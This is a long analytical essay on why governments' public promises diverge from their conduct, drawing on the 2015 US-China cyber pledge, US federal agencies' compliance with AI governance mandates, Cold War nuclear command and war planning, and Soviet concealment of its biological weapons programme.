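Governments act on what they believe the payoffs are. Suppose that the real value of *T* is 5 and the chance of detection is 0.25. Restraint is then the better choice for both patient states. But if one of them believes that secret cheating is worth 10 to the other, it will calculate that the chance of detection must reach 0.39 to deter its rival, conclude that the rival must be cheating, and perhaps start cheating itself. The bargain would collapse even though both sides had good reason to keep it. Exaggerated claims about what a technology can do might have this effect.

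Monitoring can also produce false accusations, which make restraint less valuable to an honest state. If such a state faces a 5% chance per period that its rival will wrongly accuse it and end the bargain, the detection rate that a patient state needs in the first row of the table rises from 0.11 to about 0.21. A more suspicious monitor may therefore weaken the agreement even if it catches more cheats.

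The model also treats each government as one actor with one set of payoffs, but a military unit or a contractor may receive most of the gain from cheating, while the foreign ministry and exporters suffer when the bargain ends. The state could then cheat even if its leaders were sincere. Raising the penalty on the country would not help much unless the leaders could pass it on to the people who cheat.

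### Promises that outlive their reasons

A promise can also start out sincere and become inconvenient. Finland joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines, which is good evidence that it was sincere. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed Finland's view of what it needed to defend its long border with Russia. Finland gave the required six months' notice in July 2025 and left the treaty in January 2026. Because it reversed its policy openly, other states did not have to discover the change for themselves.

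In the model's terms, either the temptation or the value of the bargain had changed. An agreement may be well designed when *T* is 5 and monitors have a 20% chance of catching a cheat. If technical progress later raises *T* to 10, that 20% chance is only about half of what is required, even though the text is the same and every party signed in good faith.

Governments that lose interest in a treaty do not always leave it. Simmons notes that no government had formally withdrawn from any of the six human rights treaties she studied. Some members had probably stopped supporting a treaty they had joined. Leaving attracts attention, so quietly neglecting a treaty may be easier.

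A change of government can have the same effect without any change in the country's circumstances. The new leaders inherit the burden of keeping a promise that their predecessors got the credit for making. The leaders of a new democracy, for example, may ratify a treaty partly to restrain whoever comes next, and their successors may see it as a rule imposed on them by their opponents.

Insincere promises can also outlast the conditions that made them safe. Augusto Pinochet's military government in Chile ratified the UN Convention against Torture in 1988. Ten years later, the convention became central to the legal case for extraditing him from Britain. Simmons cites one of Pinochet's advisers, who recalled that this possibility had never occurred to them.

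### The 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft

A pledge by the United States and China in September 2015 is a useful test of these ideas because outsiders measured some of the conduct it covered, both before and after. According to the *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two governments agreed that neither would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year, and set up a hotline.

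The pledge did not cover spying for national security, and it included no inspections or penalties. But in the weeks before Xi's visit, news reports had described US preparations to sanction Chinese individuals and companies over hacking. President Obama repeated the threat while standing beside Xi and asked, "Are words followed by action?", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama, China's Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying* (2015). The threat of sanctions gave China an obvious reason to make a promise, whether or not it planned to keep it.

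Intrusions did fall, and the most detailed figures come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the US security company FireEye. It reviewed the activity of 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests, and identified 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of which affected US networks. According to a Washington Post report quoted in China Digital Times (2016), intrusions fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016.

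But the decline began in earnest in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought China might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity. An analyst who compared only the year before the pledge with the year after would have credited the pledge with too much of the decline.

The break-ins also continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups entered corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. At one US technology company, a group collected data on navigation software into compressed files, probably to steal it. Laura Galante of FireEye said in Fortune's *China’s Cyber Spying on the U.S. Has Drastically Changed* (2016) that her company had seen groups package data like this but had not observed the theft itself. Carrier Management (2016) reported that nine months after the pledge, a US official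 said only that the government was "still doing an assessment".

The number of intrusions is also an imperfect measure of compliance, because the pledge prohibited only theft for a commercial purpose. Navigation software, for example, is useful to both armies and companies. FireEye acknowledged that it could not always tell whether spying was commercial without knowing who ended up using the data.

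There are several competing explanations for the fall:

- *American pressure.* In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, the first such charges against foreign officials, and the decline began at about that time. John Carlin, a senior Justice Department official, compared the US approach to "a giant 'No trespassing' sign" in MIT Technology Review.
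- *Xi's reforms at home.* The Cipher Brief reports that Chinese hacking groups, including state ones, often worked for hire on the side, and that some of them also attacked Chinese companies. Xi had reasons of his own to control them. He had been cracking down on officials who misused state resources since 2012, but the main reorganisation of military hackers came on December 31, 2015, too late to have started the decline.
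- *Better concealment.* The Council on Foreign Relations warns that Chinese hackers may have become stealthier. FireEye's figures cannot rule this out, because they include only the break-ins that it found.
- *Other targets.* The Russian security company Kaspersky Lab saw a 300% rise in attacks on Russian targets by Chinese groups within two months, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. None of the 26 countries in FireEye's data was Russia, so it could have missed such a shift.

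Kaspersky also saw a sharp drop in attacks on American and British intellectual property just after the pledge, which is the best evidence that the pledge itself had some effect. The two companies had different customers and so saw different attacks. Most plausibly, pressure and domestic reform had already reduced the hacking, and the pledge reduced it somewhat further for a time. China therefore conceded less than it seemed to, since it was already doing part of what it promised.

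Later indictments cast further doubt on China's compliance with the 2015 pledge. In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three men at a Chinese security firm with hacking companies including Trimble, a US maker of satellite navigation technology. Prosecutors alleged that the men stole at least 275 megabytes of Trimble's data between December 2015 and March 2016, a period in which FireEye had observed no theft. They did not allege that the Chinese government was involved. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two other men over a hacking campaign that ran from about 2006 to 2018, alleging that they had acted in association with China's Ministry of State Security. US officials said the campaign broke the 2015 pledge. China denied the accusations, and no court has tried them.

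If both sets of charges are accurate, they point to different kinds of gap. The men who hacked Trimble may have acted on their own, in which case the state could have kept its promise even if it was unable or unwilling to control them. A theft that the Ministry of State Security ordered for commercial use would clearly have broken the promise, but the leadership still might not have known about it because, as FireEye emphasised, the Chinese state is not a single actor.

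The pledge was fragile partly because the penalty for breaking it was weak. Detection was fairly good, since private companies as well as intelligence agencies were looking for violations. In *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control Treaties*, Porter (2017) saw a future role for such companies in monitoring agreements. Washington said that it did not steal secrets for American companies, so China would not face a new wave of American theft if the bargain ended. China did stand to lose a good relationship with the United States and freedom from sanctions.

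That loss shrank when relations deteriorated anyway. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on Chinese goods after investigating how China acquired technology, including by hacking. If this cut the value of keeping the pledge from 3 to 1.5, while *P* stayed at 1 and *T* at 5, the chance of detection needed to deter a patient government would rise from 0.11 to 0.78. But the tariffs cannot explain everything, because if the Trimble charges are right, hackers in China were stealing commercial secrets within about three months of the pledge, more than two years before the tariffs.

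## How agencies and routines change what leaders announce

Leaders who mean to keep a promise still depend on others to carry it out. Officials turn the statement into a directive, and agencies turn the directive into their own rules. Then someone has to find the money, buy the equipment and train the staff before an operator does anything differently.

*Implementation* (1973), by Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, describes this problem in a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California, that needed about 70 separate agreements. A policy that passes through many hands can lose much of its content even when nobody opposes it and everyone performs fairly well. If each of six handovers preserves 90% of what the leader wanted, only about 53% (0.9⁶) survives. Real handovers are less regular than this, and a capable agency can sometimes repair a careless directive.

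### From the White House to the operator

The US government's rules for its own use of AI show what can go wrong at each step, although the examples come from several agencies and do not follow a single promise through every step.

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to "deploy trustworthy AI" in work with serious consequences for the public. Few officials would object, partly because "trustworthy" can mean many things.

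The same memo had to specify what the word meant in practice, so it set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, monitoring for harm and a way to appeal. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) explains that AI is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. This definition is narrower than the opening promise, because a tool can strongly influence a decision without being its principal basis.

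Each agency then decides which of its tools fit the definition. In August 2026, the federal personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably does not fit it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). An agency can also write rules that allow it to waive their requirements. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) describes a directive that lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but they have no expiry date, and the department does not have to tell Congress or the public about them.

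Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* that 65% of agencies had not specifically requested money for AI in their 2025 budgets. The Commerce Department called AI governance "broadly unfunded". An agency can still meet an unfunded duty, but usually by assigning it to people who already have other work.

An agency can buy a technology before checking whether its rules allow it. The Department of Homeland Security bans using AI for improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. In September 2026 its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal behaviour in advance. ICE told FedScoop that it "will assess" whether the contractor's use of AI is consistent with the department's directive. By then ICE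 will have signed the contract, so finding that it cannot use what it bought would be expensive and embarrassing.

Training may teach staff which tools they are allowed to use without teaching them to spot a bad answer. Wang and colleagues read the AI plans of 42 agencies, 37 of which intended to train their own staff. Expertise is harder to add. According to TechRadar's *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI*, fewer than 3% of the more than 56,000 technical job listings the government has posted since 2016 explicitly asked for AI skills.

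Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quotes Rudolf Rojas, an Agriculture Department IT official, who said of human review that "we just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the network. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that Homeland Security keeps its tools out of the high-risk category by pointing out that a person reviews their output. These are different departments, but one agency could easily exempt a tool because a person checks it and then cut that person's job.

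### Allison's two models

The best-known account of why governments behave this way is *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), by the political scientist Graham Allison. He argued that most people explain a government's actions as if a single mind had chosen them for a reason, and he offered two other ways to explain them.

In the organisational-process model, a government is a loose collection of large organisations, each with standard procedures. Leaders can choose among what these organisations already know how to do, but they cannot quickly add to it. An organisation's current behaviour is therefore the best predictor of what it will do next. In the bureaucratic-politics model, policy results from bargaining among officials whose jobs give them different interests, and the result may be something none of them wanted.

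The two models would explain the invented drone pledge differently. Under the first model, units approve drone strikes by whatever procedure they already use for artillery. Under the second, the order exempts anti-missile guns because the navy refused to agree to it without the exemption.

Allison expanded the article into a book, *Essence of Decision* (1971), which used the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey as one example. In his account, President Kennedy had ordered their removal before the Cuban missile crisis. They were still there when the crisis came in October 1962, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded their removal in exchange for withdrawing his own missiles from Cuba. It looked like an example of a bureaucracy failing to carry out a president's order.

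The historian Barton Bernstein checked the story against declassified records in *The Cuban Missile Crisis: Trading the Jupiters in Turkey?* (1980) and concluded that Kennedy had not ordered the missiles removed. In August 1962 the president had only asked what could be done to get them out. The story of the ignored order had come largely from people close to Kennedy, including his brother Robert, who had an interest in blaming officials. Bernstein's correction does not refute Allison's models, but it removes one of their most vivid examples.

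The evidence for another episode is firmer. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr 2020), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes the Strategic Air Command's move to Defcon 2, a high state of readiness for war, on October 24, 1962. The move was highly secret, though White House staff knew in advance. But the head of the command, General Thomas Power, sent the instructions to his commanders uncoded, apparently on purpose, and the Soviets probably learned of the alert very quickly. Civilian leaders had agreed to raise readiness, and Power then turned a secret precaution into something close to a public threat. He seems to have used the discretion that any commander has over how to carry out an order, and routine had little to do with it.

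### Policies that are separate from the work

Allison's models explain why agencies are slow to change, but not why an agency would adopt a new policy and then leave its work as it was. John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained this in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) as decoupling, the separation of an organization's formal policies from its actual work.

Organisations need approval as well as results. Legislators, funders and the public expect a proper organisation to have certain offices, plans and procedures. Having them brings money and legitimacy even if they don't improve the work, and sometimes they hinder it. An organisation can cope by adopting the expected structure, letting staff work much as before, and avoiding close inspection of the difference. It can also choose goals that are easy to meet, as when a hospital counts the patients it has treated without asking how many it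 has cured. None of this requires anyone to lie, since managers may sincerely trust their staff to follow the policy.

In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), Nils Brunsson, a Swedish scholar of organisations, argued that many organisations face demands they cannot satisfy together, as when voters want both lower taxes and better services. An organisation can respond by meeting one demand with talk and the conflicting demand with action. The talk may make the conflicting action easier, because people who have won a strong statement often stop pressing. If Brunsson is right, a campaigner who gets a minister to make an emphatic pledge may make the promised action less likely.

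Homeland Security has a ban on large-scale monitoring and ICE has a contract for monitoring services, which fits this pattern. But it also fits simpler explanations, such as that the two offices did not consult each other. To confirm Brunsson's version, someone would have to show that the ban reduced opposition to the contract, and nobody has. Decoupling is easier to test, because it predicts that offices and documents will spread faster than changes in the work.

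### US nuclear policy around 1960

In the early 1960s, American leaders reassured the public that only the president would decide whether to use nuclear weapons and that, if war came, the United States would try to spare Soviet cities. Declassified documents show that neither statement described the actual arrangements well, though for different reasons.

President Eisenhower approved instructions in January 1959 that let military commanders use nuclear weapons if the United States was under attack and they could not reach him. On January 19, 1961, the day before Kennedy's inauguration, an aide showed Kennedy the book that contained them, and Kennedy left them in place. President Johnson approved a revised version in March 1964. That autumn his election opponent, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about such advance authority, and Johnson denied that it existed. His national security adviser,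 McGeorge Bundy, urged him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Burr recounts that Johnson never corrected the record.

The gap here came from deceit by Johnson himself, who had approved the instructions only about six months earlier. There was a serious argument for them, since without them an enemy might prevent any American response by killing the president or cutting his communications. But voters choosing between Johnson and Goldwater partly on this issue were misinformed about it.

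The instructions were also more dangerous than their purpose required. If the president had died or disappeared, they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, no matter which had attacked, and even if the attack was accidental or conventional. Johnson's advisers raised the problem at a meeting on October 14, 1968, and he signed new instructions the next day. These called for a limited response against only the country that had attacked, and a non-nuclear one if the attack was conventional.

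Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, writes in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the delegation went further. He reports learning in the Pacific around 1960 that the regional commander had passed similar authority to officers below him. The documents that Burr presents concern the president's instructions, so they cannot confirm this. Ellsberg's claim is plausible because the same reasoning applies at every level of command. Hawaii could lose contact with a fleet, just as Washington could lose contact with Hawaii. Each commander's arrangement might have been sensible on its own, but together they would have given the power to start a nuclear war to far more people than the public knew.

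The second reassurance came from Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence. In a June 1962 speech at the University of Michigan, he said that the main American aim in a nuclear war should be "the destruction of the enemy's military forces, not of his civilian population". This became known as the "no cities" speech.

The war plan then in force, SIOP-62, had taken effect in April 1961 and was the first to combine the nuclear weapons of the Air Force and the Navy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff described it that June in a report for the White House. A strike by the full force would have killed about 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people, and about 104 million in China. Even the smaller force on constant alert would have caused about 80 million Soviet casualties. The alert force targeted 199 cities, and the full force targeted 295.

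Ellsberg recalls a 1961 Joint Chiefs chart estimating that the plan would kill 275 million people in the Soviet Union and China, rising to 325 million within six months, and he puts the worldwide total at about 600 million. The Joint Chiefs' report gives a lower figure for the same two countries, about 212 million. The chart may have included slower deaths from fallout that the report left out, but the totals alone are not enough to confirm this. The report deserves more weight because it is a surviving document from the time, while Ellsberg published his account more than fifty years later.

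No leader had decided that so many people should die. Burr traces the numbers to standard planning procedures. Planners required a 95% assurance of destroying any target that directly threatened the United States, and meeting that standard quickly uses up weapons. If one weapon has a 75% chance of destroying a target, two weapons that succeed or fail independently have a 94% chance, enough for a 90% standard. A 95% standard requires a third weapon, which adds its own blast, fire and fallout.

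The plan also had no upper limit on the number of weapons. The planning staff in Nebraska assigned every weapon that the Air Force and Navy supplied, and nobody in the Defense Department had the authority to ask how many were enough. Eisenhower was dismayed by the plan's destructiveness but approved it. The Joint Chiefs nevertheless estimated that even a pre-emptive American attack would severely damage only 42% of Soviet strategic forces.

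Judging McNamara's speech only against a plan he had inherited would be unfair. A new plan later that summer gave the president options that held back attacks on cities. But many military targets were in or near cities, and a bomb aimed at an airfield can destroy the town beside it. By September 1963, McNamara himself was defining the force needed for deterrence as one that could kill 30% of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. This standard was for deciding how many missiles to buy, not for choosing targets, but it is hard to reconcile with the speech.

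The planners remained independent after him. Presidents Carter and Reagan also issued guidance on limited strikes and on sparing cities, but Burr finds that the plans developed without reference to it. Secrecy and the distance between Washington and Nebraska contributed to this, and no civilian office was responsible for comparing the plan with the guidance. Pentagon civilians gained some control in the mid-1980s but reviewed the plan thoroughly only after the Cold War ended.

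### What Stanford found in federal agencies

Researchers can check in peacetime whether an agency has published a list of its AI systems. Two studies led from Stanford University could therefore measure the gap between what leaders announced and what agencies did, which historians of nuclear planning can only reconstruct.

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, examined two executive orders and a statute on AI from 2019 and 2020. They searched public sources in late 2022 and could confirm that the government had complied with only 11 of 45 requirements. For most of the others, they could not tell whether the government had complied.

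One of the orders told agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses by March 2022. Of the 220 agencies and sub-agencies it seemed to cover, 168 (76%) had not. Some may have had nothing to report, so the researchers also looked at 49 that an earlier survey had found using AI, and 23 of these (47%) had no inventory. This smaller group gives the better estimate of non-compliance and is the source of the finding that nearly half of agencies failed to publish.

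The inventories that did appear were uneven. Customs and Border Protection left out a facial recognition system for travellers that had its own public website. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration listed 36 uses, perhaps partly to show why it deserved more funding for AI. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that only five of 20 agencies gave complete information in their 2022 inventories.

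Lawrence and colleagues blame weak capacity and vague instructions. The orders did not make clear which agencies they covered, whether sub-agencies should report separately, or whether an agency with no AI had to say so. Timing may also have contributed. The president ordered the inventories in December 2020, after losing an election, and officials may have doubted that the policy would last.

Two years later Wang and colleagues examined how 266 agencies handled new requirements and found much better compliance. 12% of agencies had published a plan under the 2019 order, while 86% had met a similar 2024 requirement. The two percentages cover different groups of agencies and different documents.

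| | Earlier duty | Later duty |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the plan | How the agency might regulate AI that others use | How the agency will govern its own AI |
| Agencies counted | About 40 with regulatory powers | 24 major agencies and 11 other large ones |
| Deadline | May 2021 | September 2024 |
| Date of the count | November 2022 | October 2024 |
| Agencies that complied | 5 (12%) | 30 (86%) |

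The government never published a list of the agencies that the earlier duty covered. The researchers asked for one, received no answer and made their own. The 86% figure is for large agencies, which have more staff to write plans, and it includes agencies that only had to declare that they did not use AI. Of all 86 parent-level agencies subject to the later duty, 55 (64%) complied.

Even so, the improvement was real. The earlier count included agencies that complied up to 18 months late, while the later one included only those that complied on time or less than a month late. If the later count had stopped on the day of the deadline, the compliance rate would still have been 63% (22 of the 35 large agencies), about five times the earlier rate.

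One of the five early plans, from the Energy Department, had "None" in every section. The later plans were fuller, but they became less detailed as they got closer to daily work, as Meyer and Rowan would have predicted. Of 42 agencies with plans, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI and 25 were developing guidance on generative AI, but only 14 specified safeguards for it and nine explained how the safeguards worked. Similarly, 71 of the 80 chief AI officers whom agencies had publicly named also held another job, such as chief information officer. That may be sensible in a small agency, as some of them told the researchers, but officers in larger agencies said a full-time role would help. Wang and colleagues warn of "compliance theater" and acknowledge that they measured formal compliance, not whether it improved the use of AI.

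### The April 2026 deadline

OMB's 2025 memo gave agencies until April 3, 2026, to put the required safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. The Biden administration had imposed similar requirements in March 2024, so agencies had had about two years to prepare.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what reporters found when they contacted 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine safeguard fields for 90 tools in use, including some that help doctors review colonoscopies, and had withdrawn or retired four others. The Labor Department said it had stopped using anything that did not comply. NASA said its one high-impact tool had the proper guardrails, although its own inventory listed an independent review as unfinished. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published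 no update.

Some agencies met the deadline by reclassifying their systems. The Energy Department changed two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant from high-impact to not high-impact, so the safeguards no longer applied. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may well have been correct, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, but outsiders can't tell without a written explanation. OPM's *Use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process* notes that officials must send that explanation to the agency's chief AI officer, but the public may never see it.

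Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, three months late. It generally filled in the safeguard sections and raised one airport screening tool to high-impact. It also downgraded, without explanation, a mobile identity tool for travellers and erased the safeguard entries it had previously completed. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot" status, which exempts a tool from most of the requirements, though the reader had been operating since September 2025. ICE had also been using a translation tool in immigration interviews for a year while the inventory listed it as not yet deployed. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that the department and ICE had missed even minimal transparency standards.

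Downgrading predates both this deadline and this administration. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that in 2024 the Department of Homeland Security first classified 33% of its AI uses as affecting safety or rights, then reduced the share to 20%.

An agency's inventory can also omit high-impact AI because the agency did not check carefully. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact AI, but its inspector general has since called for better classification of such uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS was using AI in hundreds of ways and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

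### Telling drift from disobedience

An agency that has not done what a leader announced has disobeyed only if someone there received a clear order, had the means to carry it out and chose not to. In the Jupiter story nobody disobeyed, because there was no order. The Nebraska planners did have presidential guidance, but the records that might show whether they rejected it or never had to apply it are still secret.

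Most of the missing inventories in 2022 look like drift rather than deliberate resistance. The instructions were vague, there was little money, and agencies faced no obvious penalty. After Stanford released its findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies published an inventory or an explanation. Some of them may have been about to publish anyway, but officials determined to resist would probably not have given in to a university study.

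Homeland Security's conduct in 2026 is harder to excuse as drift, because the department had a clear deadline and plenty of notice. A partial government shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days, which could explain late paperwork. The shutdown would not justify running a high-impact tool without safeguards after April 3, when the department was supposed to stop using such tools. The July inventory does not show whether the department kept running tools without safeguards or had put the safeguards in place without reporting them. The department's reclassifications are a different kind of gap because the rules allow them, though it was using a loophole if it made them to escape the safeguards.

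Attention from senior leaders made a clear difference to the paperwork. Between the two Stanford studies, the White House required each agency to name a responsible official, supplied a template, set a standard web address for inventories and publicly tracked progress. These steps required few resources. Leaders can also rewrite a short document quickly once they care about it, as Johnson did with the launch instructions in 1968. The war plan took decades longer to change because a large staff had to change its work, and civilians needed the authority and expertise to check the result.

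Resources have changed less. Only 20 agencies asked for staff to support their chief AI officers in the 2025 budget, and none outside the Defense Department asked for more than nine people. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) records 3,611 federal uses of AI, up from 1,757 a year earlier. Better reporting accounts for part of the increase. But if the number of systems doubles while the number of reviewers stays the same, each system gets half as much attention, even in an agency that has published every plan on time.

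## How secrecy keeps a gap open

People can notice a gap between a government's words and its conduct only if they can see both. Secrecy reduces the number who can, inside and outside the government. For example, the American nuclear planners in Nebraska could work for years without reference to presidential guidance partly because so few civilians had read the war plan.

Governments usually restrict information in two ways. Classification limits it to people with a security clearance. Compartmentation divides it further, so each cleared person sees only the part their job requires. Both limit the damage one spy can do, but they also affect policy.

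A diplomat who hasn't been told about a secret programme can deny it in good faith, perhaps more convincingly than a colleague who knows about it. Specialists who might have called the programme illegal or useless never hear of it, and legislators approve its budget under an uninformative name. Everyone who signs an order or repeats a denial gains a personal reason to keep the secret, so the programme gets harder to stop each year.

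Compartmentation can lead a government to undermine its own true statements. In November 1969 President Nixon announced the end of the US offensive biological weapons programme, and the military then destroyed its stocks. But in testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the arms control scholar Leitenberg describes how the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the programme was secretly continuing. Other agencies did not know about the operation. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year, after about a year and a half.

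### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and the treaty took effect in March 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971.

Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Alibek, its former first deputy chief, calls it the state pharmaceutical agency in his memoir *Biohazard* and describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. The defence, agriculture and health ministries also had facilities. Leitenberg writes that at least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if the leadership expected a major war.

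A 2013 presentation from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, describes three explanations of the work, each for a different group. Local people heard that the institutes did civilian research, which made up about 15% of the work. Many employees heard that they were developing defences against biological attack, as the treaty allows. Only those with a special "F clearance" officially learned that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 staff had this clearance.

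Restricting how many people know a secret can make it much less likely to come out. If each person who knows it has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, a secret shared by 30 people has about a 26% chance of coming out that year, while one shared by 4,200 is almost certain to. Real people do not act so independently, and many at the institutes probably guessed what the work was for. CISSM quotes a remark by Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, that one would have to be very young not to understand its purpose. The clearance system may have been as useful for letting people avoid the question as for keeping them ignorant.

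Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the treaty. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, had reported that it was in force, but did not print the articles that ban the weapons and require states to destroy them. Scientists at the military institutes did know about the treaty, but their superiors told them that the United States was breaking it.

Secrecy also weakened the programme's critics. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) recounts that some defence officials in the late 1960s considered biological weapons ineffective, and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. He thinks supporters probably answered them with intelligence claiming that American universities and companies had taken over the US programme. Anyone without access to the raw intelligence would have struggled to dispute this. The new programme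 was about to become illegal, so it was classified above nuclear work, and probably only a few people even on the General Staff knew it was being considered. Many organisations that normally took part in weapons decisions had no say in this one, though Zilinskas attributes this to their unfamiliarity with the new biotechnology.

This is a reconstruction, since the main Soviet records remain secret, but it would help explain why the Soviet Union built an enormous capacity to make biological agents when its delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, except for Alaska. Historians still do not know when the military meant to use the weapons or against whom. CISSM suggests that the programme may have been a case of weapons acquisition "run amok".

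The false American messages could have encouraged the programme, but Leitenberg thinks they made no difference, because the Central Committee papers he consulted never mention them and his interviews gave him no reason to think otherwise. However, those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are better evidence about why the programme continued than about why it began.

### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

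In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, report that the leak killed at least 68 people and happened because maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes that the true toll is uncertain, partly because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

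Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. This cover story was plausible because anthrax occurred naturally in the area and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. When Washington raised the outbreak in 1980, the Soviet news agency responded with an article called "A Germ of Lying". Soviet diplomats told the Americans that their protests were harming the treaty.

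The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to examine its evidence on the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. He doubted that an accident had caused the deaths. He had some reason for caution, because American claims that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" turned out to be unsubstantiated. In 1988 Soviet scientists presented selected autopsy data in the United States, and Meselson called their explanation, that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, "completely plausible". The next year he told the Senate that the evidence supported it.

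He could not check it, because Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners. When Moscow let his team visit in June 1992, they saw autopsy slides with the damage typical of inhaled anthrax. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), their study in *Science*, found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military facility, the direction the wind had blown shortly before the outbreak.

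By then Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had admitted the truth, first to President Bush in February 1992 and then in a Russian newspaper interview that May. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the accident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in '79* (1992), he said that he had complained to the head of the KGB, who told the defence minister to close the laboratories, but that the military had moved them to another region. He said he had kept quiet because "nobody has asked me about it." This account is convenient for Yeltsin because it clears him, but Wampler and Blanton confirm that Moscow set up a new anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, after the accident.

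### Why Gorbachev did not end it

Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to large cuts in nuclear and conventional weapons over his military's objections, yet he failed to end the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Politburo was discussing the programme by November 1986, which CISSM attributes to negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty that could have brought foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. The plan was to destroy the stockpiles and keep everything else, but the military and Biopreparat still obtained repeated extensions.

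In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain, and Soviet officials realised he could expose them. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, the journalist David Hoffman (2010) published documents on what followed. On January 5, 1990, the Foreign Ministry proposed to 15 officials that Moscow tell the West it was investigating the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and that it exchange some information. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict all previous Soviet statements. Within a week Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the wording. Two Central Committee staff members still complained that he had "no right to disclose" such information.

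Yazov had a point. After fifteen years of denials, even a small admission would have cast doubt on the other denials and on the people who had made them.

The American and British ambassadors protested formally on May 14, 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a memo that described the biological weapons programme selectively and, according to CISSM, claimed that the United States had one too. That August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, replied to the Americans. His talking points, *Biological weapons*, include the sentence "We have no biological weapons" and an offer of visits to any biological facility the Americans had named.

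Shevardnadze had taken part in the discussions about concealment, and when Alibek brought Karpov the official answer to the protest, Karpov told him that he knew none of it was true. Compartmentation may have kept junior diplomats uninformed and therefore sincere, but the ministry's leaders lied after losing an internal argument about whether to say a little more.

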